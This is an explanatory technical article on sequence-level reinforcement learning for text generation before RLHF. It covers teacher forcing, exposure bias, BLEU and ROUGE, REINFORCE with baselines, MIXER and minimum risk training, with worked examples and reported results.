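# Sequence-level reinforcement learning for text generation before RLHF

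## Word-by-word training and scores for whole outputs

Sequence-level reinforcement learning for text generation trains language models on the quality of the complete texts they produce. The model writes a whole text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Between 2015 and about 2020, researchers applied this method to machine translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue. The scores came mostly from hand-made rules or from automatic metrics, which compare an output with a text that a person wrote for the same input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard step in building chatbots, uses many of the same methods but usually gets its scores from a model trained on people's comparisons of outputs.

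Researchers developed these methods because they were dissatisfied with the usual way of training text generation models, which trains the model on human-written text one word at a time, without using any text the model generates itself.

### How the models write

Nearly all the models in this literature are autoregressive: they produce text from left to right, one word after another. Given an input $x$ (a German sentence, a news article, a photograph) and the words written so far, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special marker that ends the output. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a complete output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

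$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The model outputs only probabilities, so a separate decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same input can give different outputs. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most probable output. Suppose a two-word output can begin with "the" (probability 0.6) or "a" (0.4), and the best second word has probability 0.5 after "the" but 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding picks "the" and ends with an output of probability 0.30, although the best output beginning with "a" has probability 0.36.

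Beam search makes such mistakes rarer by keeping the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step instead of just one. With $k = 2$, it would find the better output in this example. The computation grows in proportion to $k$. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) write in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that beam search usually adds one or two points of BLEU, the standard score for machine translation.

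### Teacher forcing and two complaints about it

A training set pairs each input with a reference: a translation, summary or caption that a person wrote. Cross-entropy training, which many papers call maximum likelihood training, raises the probability of the reference $y^*$ by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

Each term concerns one word, conditioned on the words before it in the reference. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", training raises the probability of "killed" after "police". It then supplies "killed" as the next input, even if the model gave "shot" a higher probability, and raises the probability of "the". This practice is called teacher forcing, and *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), a survey of sequence models, traces it to Williams and Zipser (1989). It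 takes little compute and is stable, because every word of every reference gives the model a definite target.

Ranzato and his colleagues at Facebook AI Research made two criticisms of word-by-word training. They called one of them exposure bias, a term that is still used. During training the model continues correct prefixes (a prefix is the text so far), but in use it must continue its own, which may contain mistakes. Its training never covered prefixes with mistakes, so one mistake makes another more likely, and errors can accumulate over the sentence.

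It is not obvious how much damage this does. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats teacher forcing as the possible cause and exposure bias as the symptom, and objects to using the two terms interchangeably. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution perfectly under teacher forcing, and its own prefixes would then have the same distribution as the reference prefixes. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalize, and its size depends on the model, the data and the task. It seems to vary a good deal between domains. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality in models that generate audio, but cites evidence that text models may suffer little.

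The other complaint is metric mismatch. Cross-entropy measures the probability of each reference word, whereas researchers judge the finished system by a score for its whole output. A change that lowers the loss more can therefore improve the output less. Suppose the model chooses between two words by greedy decoding. Raising the probability of the correct word from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the loss by about 0.41 but does not change the output, because the model already picked that word. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the loss by only 0.04 but replaces a wrong word with the right one.

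The same paper raised both complaints and proposed one algorithm for both, but a method can address one without addressing the other. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced for text in 2015 and which Ranzato and colleagues discuss under the name Data as Demonstrator, sometimes feeds the model its own previous word in place of the reference word, and does so more often as training goes on. This exposes the model to its own mistakes, but the loss is still cross-entropy on single words, and the target is still the reference word at that position. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the procedure trains the model to write "walk" again.

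Conversely, a metric can shape training without the model ever continuing a prefix of its own. For example, one could make altered copies of each reference, score them with the metric, and run ordinary teacher forcing on the copies, with more weight on the better ones. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) lists the mismatch in prefixes and the mismatch between loss and metric as two separate limitations of cross-entropy training. When a method from this period changes both the prefixes and the loss, a higher score alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

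### BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in the reference. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. For each length $n$, let $l_n$ be the number of n-grams in the translation and $m_n$ the number of those that match the reference, where a repeated n-gram counts no more often than it occurs there. The precision is $p_n = m_n / l_n$, and with n-grams of up to $N$ words (normally four) the score is

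$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - \text{len}(R)/\text{len}(T)}\right) \times \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

where $T$ is the translation and $R$ the reference. The left-hand factor is the brevity penalty. Without it a system could earn high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of; with it, a translation half as long as its reference keeps about 37 percent of its score. The right-hand factor is a geometric mean, which has an awkward consequence for single sentences: if any one of the four precisions is zero, the whole score is zero.

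An example from *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) shows how easily that happens. The reference is "police killed the gunman" and the translation is "police kill the gunman". Three of the four words match, but the only longer sequence that matches is "the gunman". The precisions for sequences of one to four words are 3/4, 1/3, 0/2 and 0/1, so this nearly correct sentence scores zero, as a string of random words would.

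Smoothing fixes this by adjusting the counts. Lin and Och used a version that adds one to both the matches and the totals for every length above one. The precisions become 3/4, 2/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.5.

BLEU's designers meant it for whole documents, where the counts pool over many sentences and some four-word sequence nearly always matches. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, so BLEU's weakness on single sentences matters much more there. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested seven kinds of smoothing against human judgments of which of two translations was better. For translation into English, the rank correlation rose from 0.165 without smoothing to 0.236 with the best method. This means that BLEU agreed with the human preference on about 58 percent of pairs without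 smoothing and 62 percent with it, counting ties as half. BLEU is therefore a rather noisy guide to the quality of a single sentence, though it ranked whole translation systems far better, with a correlation of 0.887 on a different measure.

The choice of smoothing method may matter less than that noise. Chen and Cherry used the smoothed scores to tune older statistical translation systems with a small set of features, and found no significant differences between the methods, or between smoothing and not smoothing.

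ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation (*ROUGE*, 2004), is the usual family of scores for summaries. In its basic form, it divides the number of matches by the length of the reference, rather than the length of the output as BLEU does, and so measures how much of the reference the summary covers. ROUGE-2 counts matches of two-word sequences. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "police kill the gunman", that series is "police … the gunman", which is three words out of four and scores 0.75.

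The same example shows a limit of counting overlaps. Lin and Och also consider the translation "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom. It gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.5, lower than the better translation's. Smoothed BLEU gives both translations 0.5, because each matches three single words and one pair.

CIDEr is a score for image captions, where a data set typically provides several references per image. It compares the n-grams of a caption with those of each reference and averages the similarities. N-grams that appear in the reference captions of more images get less weight, so matching "fire hydrant" raises the score more than matching a common phrase like "a man".

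### Making the score the objective

None of these scores can directly replace the cross-entropy loss, because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every word of the greedy output, and so BLEU, unchanged. When a word does change, BLEU jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

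The way out is to optimize an average. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, and each action is the choice of the next word. When the output is complete it earns a reward $r(y)$, for instance its smoothed BLEU. The sequence-level objective is the reward that the policy earns on average when one samples from it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

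The reward of any particular sentence is fixed, but the sentence's probability changes smoothly with $\theta$. $J$ therefore has a gradient even though $r$ has none.

Nobody can compute the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word outputs. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient from samples instead. The derivation takes a few lines, here in the form that *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives for the general case. Since $r(y)$ does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

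$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is not yet something one can estimate by sampling, because it is not an average over outputs of the model: the probabilities appear only inside the gradient. The rule for differentiating a logarithm puts them back:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

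Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is an average over the model's own outputs. One samples an output, computes its reward, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the output's log-probability, and takes a step in that direction. The reward enters only as a multiplier. At no point does the algorithm differentiate it, so any procedure that returns a number will do, whether BLEU, a hand-written rule or a person's rating.

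The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so for a single sample the estimate becomes

$$r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Apart from its sign, the REINFORCE gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with two changes. First, the target words are sampled from the model, so it trains on its own prefixes, which addresses exposure bias. Second, the reward, which comes from the metric, scales the whole update, which addresses metric mismatch. Training still differs somewhat from use, because REINFORCE trains on sampled outputs, while most systems of the period decoded greedily or with beam search.

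### Why a baseline costs nothing on average

In practice researchers subtract a baseline $b$, a reference value for the reward, and use $r(y) - b$ in place of $r(y)$. It may look as though this would change what the model learns. The extra term, however, averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

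The probabilities of all outputs always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument requires only that the baseline $b$ not depend on the sampled output whose score it is subtracted from. The baseline may depend on the input, and for a given word it may also depend on the preceding words.

The baseline changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with reward 0.8 and B with reward 0.6, and one parameter $\theta$ that raises the probability of A, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $p = 0.5$ the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an estimate of +0.40 and sampling B gives −0.30. The average, +0.05, is correct, but half the time the update makes the worse output more probable because its reward is positive. With a baseline of 0.7, the expected reward, the estimate is +0.05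 for either output. Real problems are never this neat, but there too an update makes the sampled output more probable only if its reward exceeds the baseline.

The estimate remains noisy even with a baseline. Policy gradients that rely on sampled outcomes generally have high variance (Li, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and text adds another difficulty because a single reward covers the entire sentence. One wrong verb in a twenty-word translation lowers the weight on every word, including the nineteen good ones.

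### Older versions of both ideas

Machine translation researchers routinely optimized the evaluation score directly well before neural networks took over the field. Statistical translation systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as fluency under a language model or word count. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights using the metric itself. Because the sum is linear, varying one weight while the others stay fixed moves each candidate's total along a straight line, and the winning candidate changes only where two lines cross. The output and its score stay constant between crossings. The algorithm can therefore compute the exact error for every value of the weight on a given set of candidates, combine the results over all sentences, and pick the best value (Macherey, Och and colleagues,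 2008, *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*).

This needs no derivatives, but it does not carry over to a neural network, which has millions of parameters that do not enter the score linearly. The tuning procedure in Chen and Cherry's experiments is closer to the later methods. It maximized the expected sentence-level BLEU of a linear model, with up to nearly 7,000 features, over lists of 100 candidates per sentence. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) brought an expected-loss objective to neural translation and cited Och's work as a precursor.

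Training a model on its own predictions has a separate history in structured prediction (the study of models whose outputs have many interdependent parts) and imitation learning. SEARN, which Hal Daumé, John Langford and Daniel Marcu published in 2009, lets the model make a sequence of decisions, searches for the best action at each point, and trains a classifier to choose that action. In DAgger, a similar method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and these examples join the training set for the next round.

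Both require a person or program that can identify the right next step after a mistake, which is the hard part for text. Once a translation has started differently from the reference, the reference no longer shows which word should follow, and Ranzato and colleagues regard computing the best one as generally intractable. One exception is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two strings, for which Sabour and colleagues found an efficient exact method. In their example, the reference is "as he talks his wife" and a speech recognizer has written "as e". Continuing with "e", "h" or a space can each still lead to a total of one error, so all three are correct targets. BLEU, which pools counts and takes a geometric mean, has no comparably simple solution.

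REINFORCE needs no expert, only a score for the finished output, which every automatic metric provides. But a model that starts out choosing words at random learns little from such a score, because almost nothing it writes will match the reference. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, and their algorithm, MIXER, starts from a model that cross-entropy training has already made competent.

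## MIXER: moving from supervised training to REINFORCE

A model with random parameters gives every word in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the reference consists of ten different words. A random ten-word output then has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one word of the reference. The other 99 percent of samples all get a BLEU of zero, so their rewards can't be used to tell which output was better. ROUGE-2 requires two matching words in a row, so fewer than one random sample in a million would score above zero. Even a sample that scores above zero teaches the model little, because its reward applies to all ten words, nine of which were probably wrong.

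Like Ranzato and colleagues, Ding and Soricut (2017) could not train any meaningful model from scratch. In *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, they tried a plain policy gradient without a baseline. Wiseman and Rush (2016) had the same difficulty without REINFORCE. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, they penalized the model whenever the reference dropped out of the beam, and it learned nothing from a random start. They suspected that a loss on whole sequences gives too sparse a signal, but left the question open.

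MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, therefore begins with ordinary cross-entropy training. Ranzato and colleagues measure the benefit by perplexity, roughly the effective number of word choices at each step. For a random model, perplexity is close to the vocabulary size, about 10,000. A good language model trained on one of their data sets had a perplexity of 50. Over ten words, this difference reduces the effective number of outputs from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$. That is still far too many to try, but the probable outputs now resemble real sentences, so many samples receive some reward, and the amount varies between them.

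### The schedule

The first stage lasts 20 epochs (passes through the training data) for headlines and captions, and 25 for translation. MIXER then splits every training sentence in two. The model still trains on the first part with cross-entropy, reading the words from the reference. It generates the last two or three words by sampling, a program scores the result, and REINFORCE trains the model on those words.

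Every five epochs the boundary moves two or three words to the left, until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. In translation, outputs have up to 25 words and the boundary moves three words at a time, so this takes eight or nine stages, or 40 to 45 epochs on top of the first 25.

The gradual schedule keeps the search small at first. If the model spreads its probability over 50 words at each step, there are effectively 2,500 ways to write the last two words, and sampling can find good ones. By the time the model also has to generate the first half of a sentence, it has already been trained to finish one.

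### One update in numbers

At each step a recurrent network, the kind of model used here, computes a score for every word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let $o_t(w)$ be the score of word $w$ at step $t$, $y_t$ the word that the model sampled, $r$ the final reward and $b_t$ the baseline at that step. The loss is the negative expected reward, and its estimated gradient with respect to the score is

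$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t(w)} \approx (r - b_t)\,\big(p_\theta(w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - \mathbf{1}[w = y_t]\big)$$

The last term is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for every other word. Suppose the output received a reward of 0.40, the baseline was 0.30 and the sampled word had a probability of 0.2. The gradient on that word's score is (0.40 − 0.30) × (0.2 − 1) = −0.08. Training moves the score against the gradient, so the score rises and the word becomes more likely.

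The scores of the other words fall in proportion to their probabilities. If there were only two other words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, their gradients would be +0.05 and +0.03. A step of size one, applied directly to the three scores, would raise the probability of the sampled word from 0.20 to about 0.22. If the reward were 0.20 instead of 0.40, all the signs would flip and the sampled word would become less likely. Cross-entropy training has no factor $r - b_t$, so the gradient for a reference word with probability 0.2 would be −0.8, ten times as large.

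### The learned baseline

The baseline of 0.30 is a prediction of the final reward. MIXER computes it with a linear regression on the recurrent network's hidden state, a vector that encodes the text so far. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. The prediction for each word depends only on the text before it, so using it as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The prediction also changes from word to word, so the same final reward can be better than expected at the third word but worse than expected at the eighth, if the sentence has begun well by then.

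Ranzato and colleagues use the squared error to adjust only the regression and do not propagate it into the network, to prevent feedback loops. The hidden state also determines the next word, so propagating the error would change the text as well as the prediction. The changed text would earn different rewards, the regression would have to adapt to them, and nothing in this cycle would favor better text. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) takes the same precaution with a small neural network as the predictor.

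MIXER's baseline is a simple linear regression. It draws on *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015), which used a separate recurrent network that read the entire input before making any prediction, and reported that REINFORCE works much better with accurate baselines. Ranzato and colleagues named better reward estimates as future work, because poor estimates can slow convergence.

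### The 2015 experiments

Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on three tasks. For summarization, the model read the first sentence of a news article from the Gigaword archive and wrote its headline. For translation, it turned German subtitles of TED talks into English, using data from the IWSLT 2014 evaluation campaign. For captioning, it described photographs from COCO, a collection with five human captions per image. The reward was ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two. All scores in the table come from greedy decoding.

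| Task | Training data | Text generator | Metric | Cross-entropy | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 179,414 pairs | simple recurrent network, 128 units | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German to English | about 153,000 sentence pairs | LSTM, 256 units | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Captions | about 80,000 images | LSTM, 512 units | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over longer stretches of text. MIXER's relative gain was about 25 percent for headlines, 17 percent for translation and 5 percent for captions. The caption scores look high partly because they use the best BLEU across an image's five reference captions.

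A higher score did not always mean a more accurate text. In one example from Ranzato and colleagues, the article says that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures to fix its finances. MIXER's headline reuses the article's words but states as fact that Greece does not take radical measures.

Beam search helped every method, but in translation it helped the supervised cross-entropy model more than MIXER. According to exact figures that Wiseman and Rush obtained, some of them privately, a beam of ten raised the cross-entropy model from 17.74 to 20.28 and MIXER from 20.73 to 21.83, so MIXER's lead shrank from 3.0 points to about 1.6. Beam search therefore gave the cross-entropy model much of the gain that MIXER had shown in greedy decoding, with no new training. Still, MIXER with greedy decoding beat the cross-entropy translation model with beam search, and took a tenth of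 the decoding time or less.

### The supervised start and the schedule

MIXER adds a supervised start and a gradual schedule to REINFORCE, and the 2015 experiments don't fully separate their effects. Ranzato and colleagues report that a loss mixing cross-entropy with REINFORCE, but without the schedule, could not make training "take off from random chance". This shows that mixing the losses doesn't overcome a random start, but leaves open what happens when a model is trained with cross-entropy first and then switched to REINFORCE for whole sentences at once. They noted that earlier work in vision and speech had done this, but said they found the gradual schedule important on all three of their tasks.

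Later experiments suggest that the supervised start contributed more to MIXER's results than the gradual schedule did. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) at first extended REINFORCE by one word per epoch, much as MIXER does. They found that the schedule brought little or no improvement on COCO, and they trained their later models on whole captions right after the supervised stage. The schedule may have mattered less there because captions are short and the supervised stage had already fed the models some of their own words. For translation, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, matched MIXER's score (20.92 against 20.73) using REINFORCE without a schedule after supervised training, although they started from a stronger supervised model.

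Liu and colleagues found MIXER very sensitive to the form of its schedule and to the learning rate, and got poor results when they used it to optimize captioning metrics other than BLEU. They attributed the problem to MIXER's assumption that every word deserves the reward of the whole sentence. Their method instead completes each partial caption several times and averages the scores to estimate a separate reward for each word. They kept the initial supervised training but dropped the mixed loss.

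Ding and Soricut removed the need for a supervised start by letting the reward help choose the words on which the model trains. The model writes some words freely, and at the remaining positions the program picks the word that most increases the score. If the reference is "a man is sitting in the park" and the model has written "a man is in", the program supplies "the". Only words supplied in this way enter the loss. Training from scratch, they reached a ROUGE-L of 37.8 on headlines, compared with 35.2 for cross-entropy. The method relies on using the reference to compute what each additional word contributes, so a reward that exists only for finished outputs cannot guide the choice of words in this way.

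Most later work kept the supervised start. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the early failures of REINFORCE, including those that Ranzato and colleagues reported, came from random or weak starting points. They found that simple forms of REINFORCE work well on large pretrained language models, which already concentrate their probability on a few words at each step. But pretraining does not help much with a format the model has never seen. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to reason in rounds and write a summary after each. It still describes a brief supervised warm-up as practically indispensable, because without it the model rarely produces well-formed summaries and rewards become sparse.

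### Weak supervised baselines

The comparison between MIXER and cross-entropy was fair in that both used the same network and data. But the networks were small and the supervised scores low, so it is unclear whether MIXER would have improved a better model by as much.

On the translation data, later supervised models passed MIXER without reinforcement learning. Wiseman and Rush used the same data splits and a text generator of the same size, but a different network to read the German sentence and a somewhat different attention mechanism (the part that selects relevant source words). Their cross-entropy model scored 22.53 with greedy decoding, against MIXER's 20.73. A year later, *Towards Neural Phrase-based Machine Translation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported 26.17 with a larger, well-tuned supervised model. By then, better architecture and tuning had added more than eight points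 to the original supervised score, compared with MIXER's three.

These comparisons did not include MIXER on the stronger models, so they cannot show how much it would have added to them. The best available evidence comes from *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* by Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), who included Ranzato and Michael Auli, both also authors of MIXER. They used expected risk training, which also optimizes the expected score but compares several outputs for each input. On the German-English data, it raised BLEU by 2.75 points with a small LSTM (from 23.93 to 26.68), but by only 0.61 with a much stronger convolutional network (from 32.23 to 32.84). The smaller gain was still well above the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1.

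Headline generation showed a similar pattern. Edunov and colleagues trained on 3.8 million pairs, about twenty times as many as in the MIXER experiments, and their supervised model scored 18.10 on ROUGE-2. Optimizing that metric directly raised the score to 18.32. The scores are not comparable with those from 2015 because the test set and the exact form of ROUGE differed, but the gain was 0.22 points, compared with 3.21 for MIXER. The weakness of the models MIXER started from probably explains much of the large improvements in 2015.

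## Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training (MRT) samples many outputs for the same input and compares them, whereas MIXER samples one and uses a learned prediction of the reward to judge whether it was better than expected. Shen and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Baidu, published their version of MRT in 2015, the same year MIXER appeared.

### Risk

The method needs a loss $\Delta(y, y^*)$ that measures how bad an output $y$ is, given the reference $y^*$. Shen and colleagues mostly used the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU, which is −1 for a perfect match. The risk is the expected loss over the training data:

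$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\Delta(y, y^*)\big]$$

With this loss, minimizing the risk is the same as maximizing the expected reward, as REINFORCE does. MRT estimates the expected reward differently.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the objective with a sentence that has only three possible translations. The table gives the loss of each translation and the probability that each of four models assigns to it.

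| Translation | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $y_2$ | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $y_3$ | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Model 1 puts half its probability on the worst translation, and its risk is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.50. Model 3 ranks the three translations correctly, but model 4 has a lower risk because it puts more probability on the best one. The risk reaches its minimum of −1.0 only when the best translation has all the probability.

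### The candidate set and its weights

A real sentence has far too many possible translations to list. For each source sentence, Shen and colleagues therefore sample 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates and add the reference. They call the resulting set $S(x)$ and give each candidate in it a weight

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

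The weights $Q(y \mid x)$ sum to one over the set $S(x)$. Training minimizes the weighted average loss, $\sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*)$, in place of the true risk.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's own probabilities affect the weights. If one candidate is 1,000 times more probable than another, it gets 1,000 times the weight with $\alpha = 1$ and about twice the weight with $\alpha = 0.1$. Shen and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.005$, which gives it only about 3.5 percent more weight. Whole sentences can differ in probability by much larger factors, but even a factor of ten billion adds only about 12 percent. At this setting $Q$ is nearly uniform, so a candidate's influence depends almost entirely on its loss.

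On the Chinese-English validation set, $\alpha = 0.005$ improved BLEU steadily, $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced it sharply, and $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave lower scores than 0.005. BLEU rose as the number of samples increased from 25 to 50 to 100, but 200 samples brought no significant further gain.

### The gradient

The published version of the paper by Shen and colleagues gives the gradient of this objective. For one source sentence it is

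$$\nabla_\theta \tilde{\mathcal{R}} = \alpha \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y \mid x)\,\big(\Delta(y, y^*) - \bar{\Delta}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average loss under $Q$. Training moves against the gradient, so candidates with a below-average loss become more probable and the others less probable.

For model 1 in the table, with $\alpha = 1$ and all three translations in the set, the average loss is −0.50. The losses of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ differ from this average by −0.5, +0.2 and 0. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives −0.10, +0.10 and 0. The update therefore pushes $y_1$ up and $y_2$ down by the same amount, and has no direct effect on $y_3$ because its loss equals the average.

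The average loss serves the same purpose as MIXER's learned baseline but does not require training an extra network. However, it is the same for every word of a candidate, while MIXER's baseline changes from word to word.

The gradient also contains $\alpha$ as an overall factor, so a smaller $\alpha$ both flattens the weights and shrinks the update. This is probably why 0.0001 did worse than 0.005. Shen and colleagues' comparison of the three values therefore can't show whether the weights or the update size caused the difference.

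### Results on three language pairs

Shen and colleagues trained RNNsearch, a recurrent translation model with attention, using cross-entropy until its validation score peaked, then switched to MRT. All scores come from beam search with a beam size of ten. For Chinese to English, the table shows the test set with the largest gain.

| Translation task | Training pairs | References per test sentence | Cross-entropy BLEU | MRT BLEU |
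|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English (NIST 2003) | 2.56 million | 4 | 33.73 | 40.93 |
| English to French | 12 million | 1 | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| English to German | 4 million | 1 | 16.45 | 18.02 |

On the five Chinese-English test sets, the gains ranged from 5.23 to 7.20 points, much more than the 1.42 and 1.57 points for French and German. Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. With four references, an output has more chances to match one of them. Chinese is also less closely related to English than French or German is, so a loss on whole sentences may help more with differences in structure. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The extra references raise BLEU scores, which inflates differences in points, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because the relative gains were also larger, at 15 to 24 percent for Chinese compared with 5 percent for French and 10 percent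 for German.

Training was moderately slower with MRT. A cluster of 20 graphics processors handled 20,000 batches of 80 sentences per hour with cross-entropy and 13,000 with MRT. Shen and colleagues also report that MRT can start from a random model, although it then takes much longer to converge. This is surprising because REINFORCE had failed from a random start. MRT probably succeeds because the candidate set always includes the reference, so at least one candidate scores well even when everything the model writes is nonsense.

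### Which loss, and what it improved

MRT can use any metric that scores a complete sentence, and researchers later tried learned metrics such as BLEURT. Shen and colleagues compared losses based on BLEU, translation edit rate (TER) and NIST on the Chinese-English validation set. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. NIST is similar to BLEU but gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

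| Training loss | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| MRT with sentence BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| MRT with sentence TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| MRT with sentence NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on TER improved TER by seven points, but training on BLEU improved it slightly more. Shen and colleagues point out that the training loss is computed on single sentences while the evaluation pools the whole test set, so even a model trained on the test metric optimizes something slightly different. More worryingly, the TER-trained model's BLEU fell slightly below that of cross-entropy training, and its NIST score dropped by more than a quarter. This may be because it learned to write shorter translations, which BLEU and NIST explicitly penalize and TER does not.

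Output length can also account for part of a gain in BLEU. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Neubig, 2016) applied MRT to Japanese-English translation of scientific papers, with the same $\alpha$ and 20 samples. Average BLEU across seven models rose from 23.5 to 26.1. But the cross-entropy models' translations were about 90 percent as long as the references, so the brevity penalty lowered their scores by roughly a tenth. After MRT, the translations were 98 percent as long as the references.

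Neubig also tried correcting the length with a bonus for each additional word during beam search, which required no new training. This raised the cross-entropy models' score to 25.2. Correcting the length alone could therefore account for nearly two thirds of MRT's gain, leaving about 0.9 points for everything else MRT changed.

### The blind comparison

Higher BLEU scores don't always mean better translations, so Shen and colleagues also asked two people to compare outputs for 100 randomly chosen Chinese sentences. The evaluators did not know which system had produced each translation. One preferred MRT for 54 sentences and cross-entropy for 22, and rated 24 equal. The other preferred MRT for 53 and cross-entropy for 25, and rated 22 equal. Excluding ties, each preferred MRT about 70 percent of the time.

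In one example, the source text describes a US delegation with a Chinese expert, two assistants from the Senate and a former State Department official. The cross-entropy model produced "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", repeating "chinese" and omitting the Senate, while the MRT model produced "two senate foreign policy assistants".

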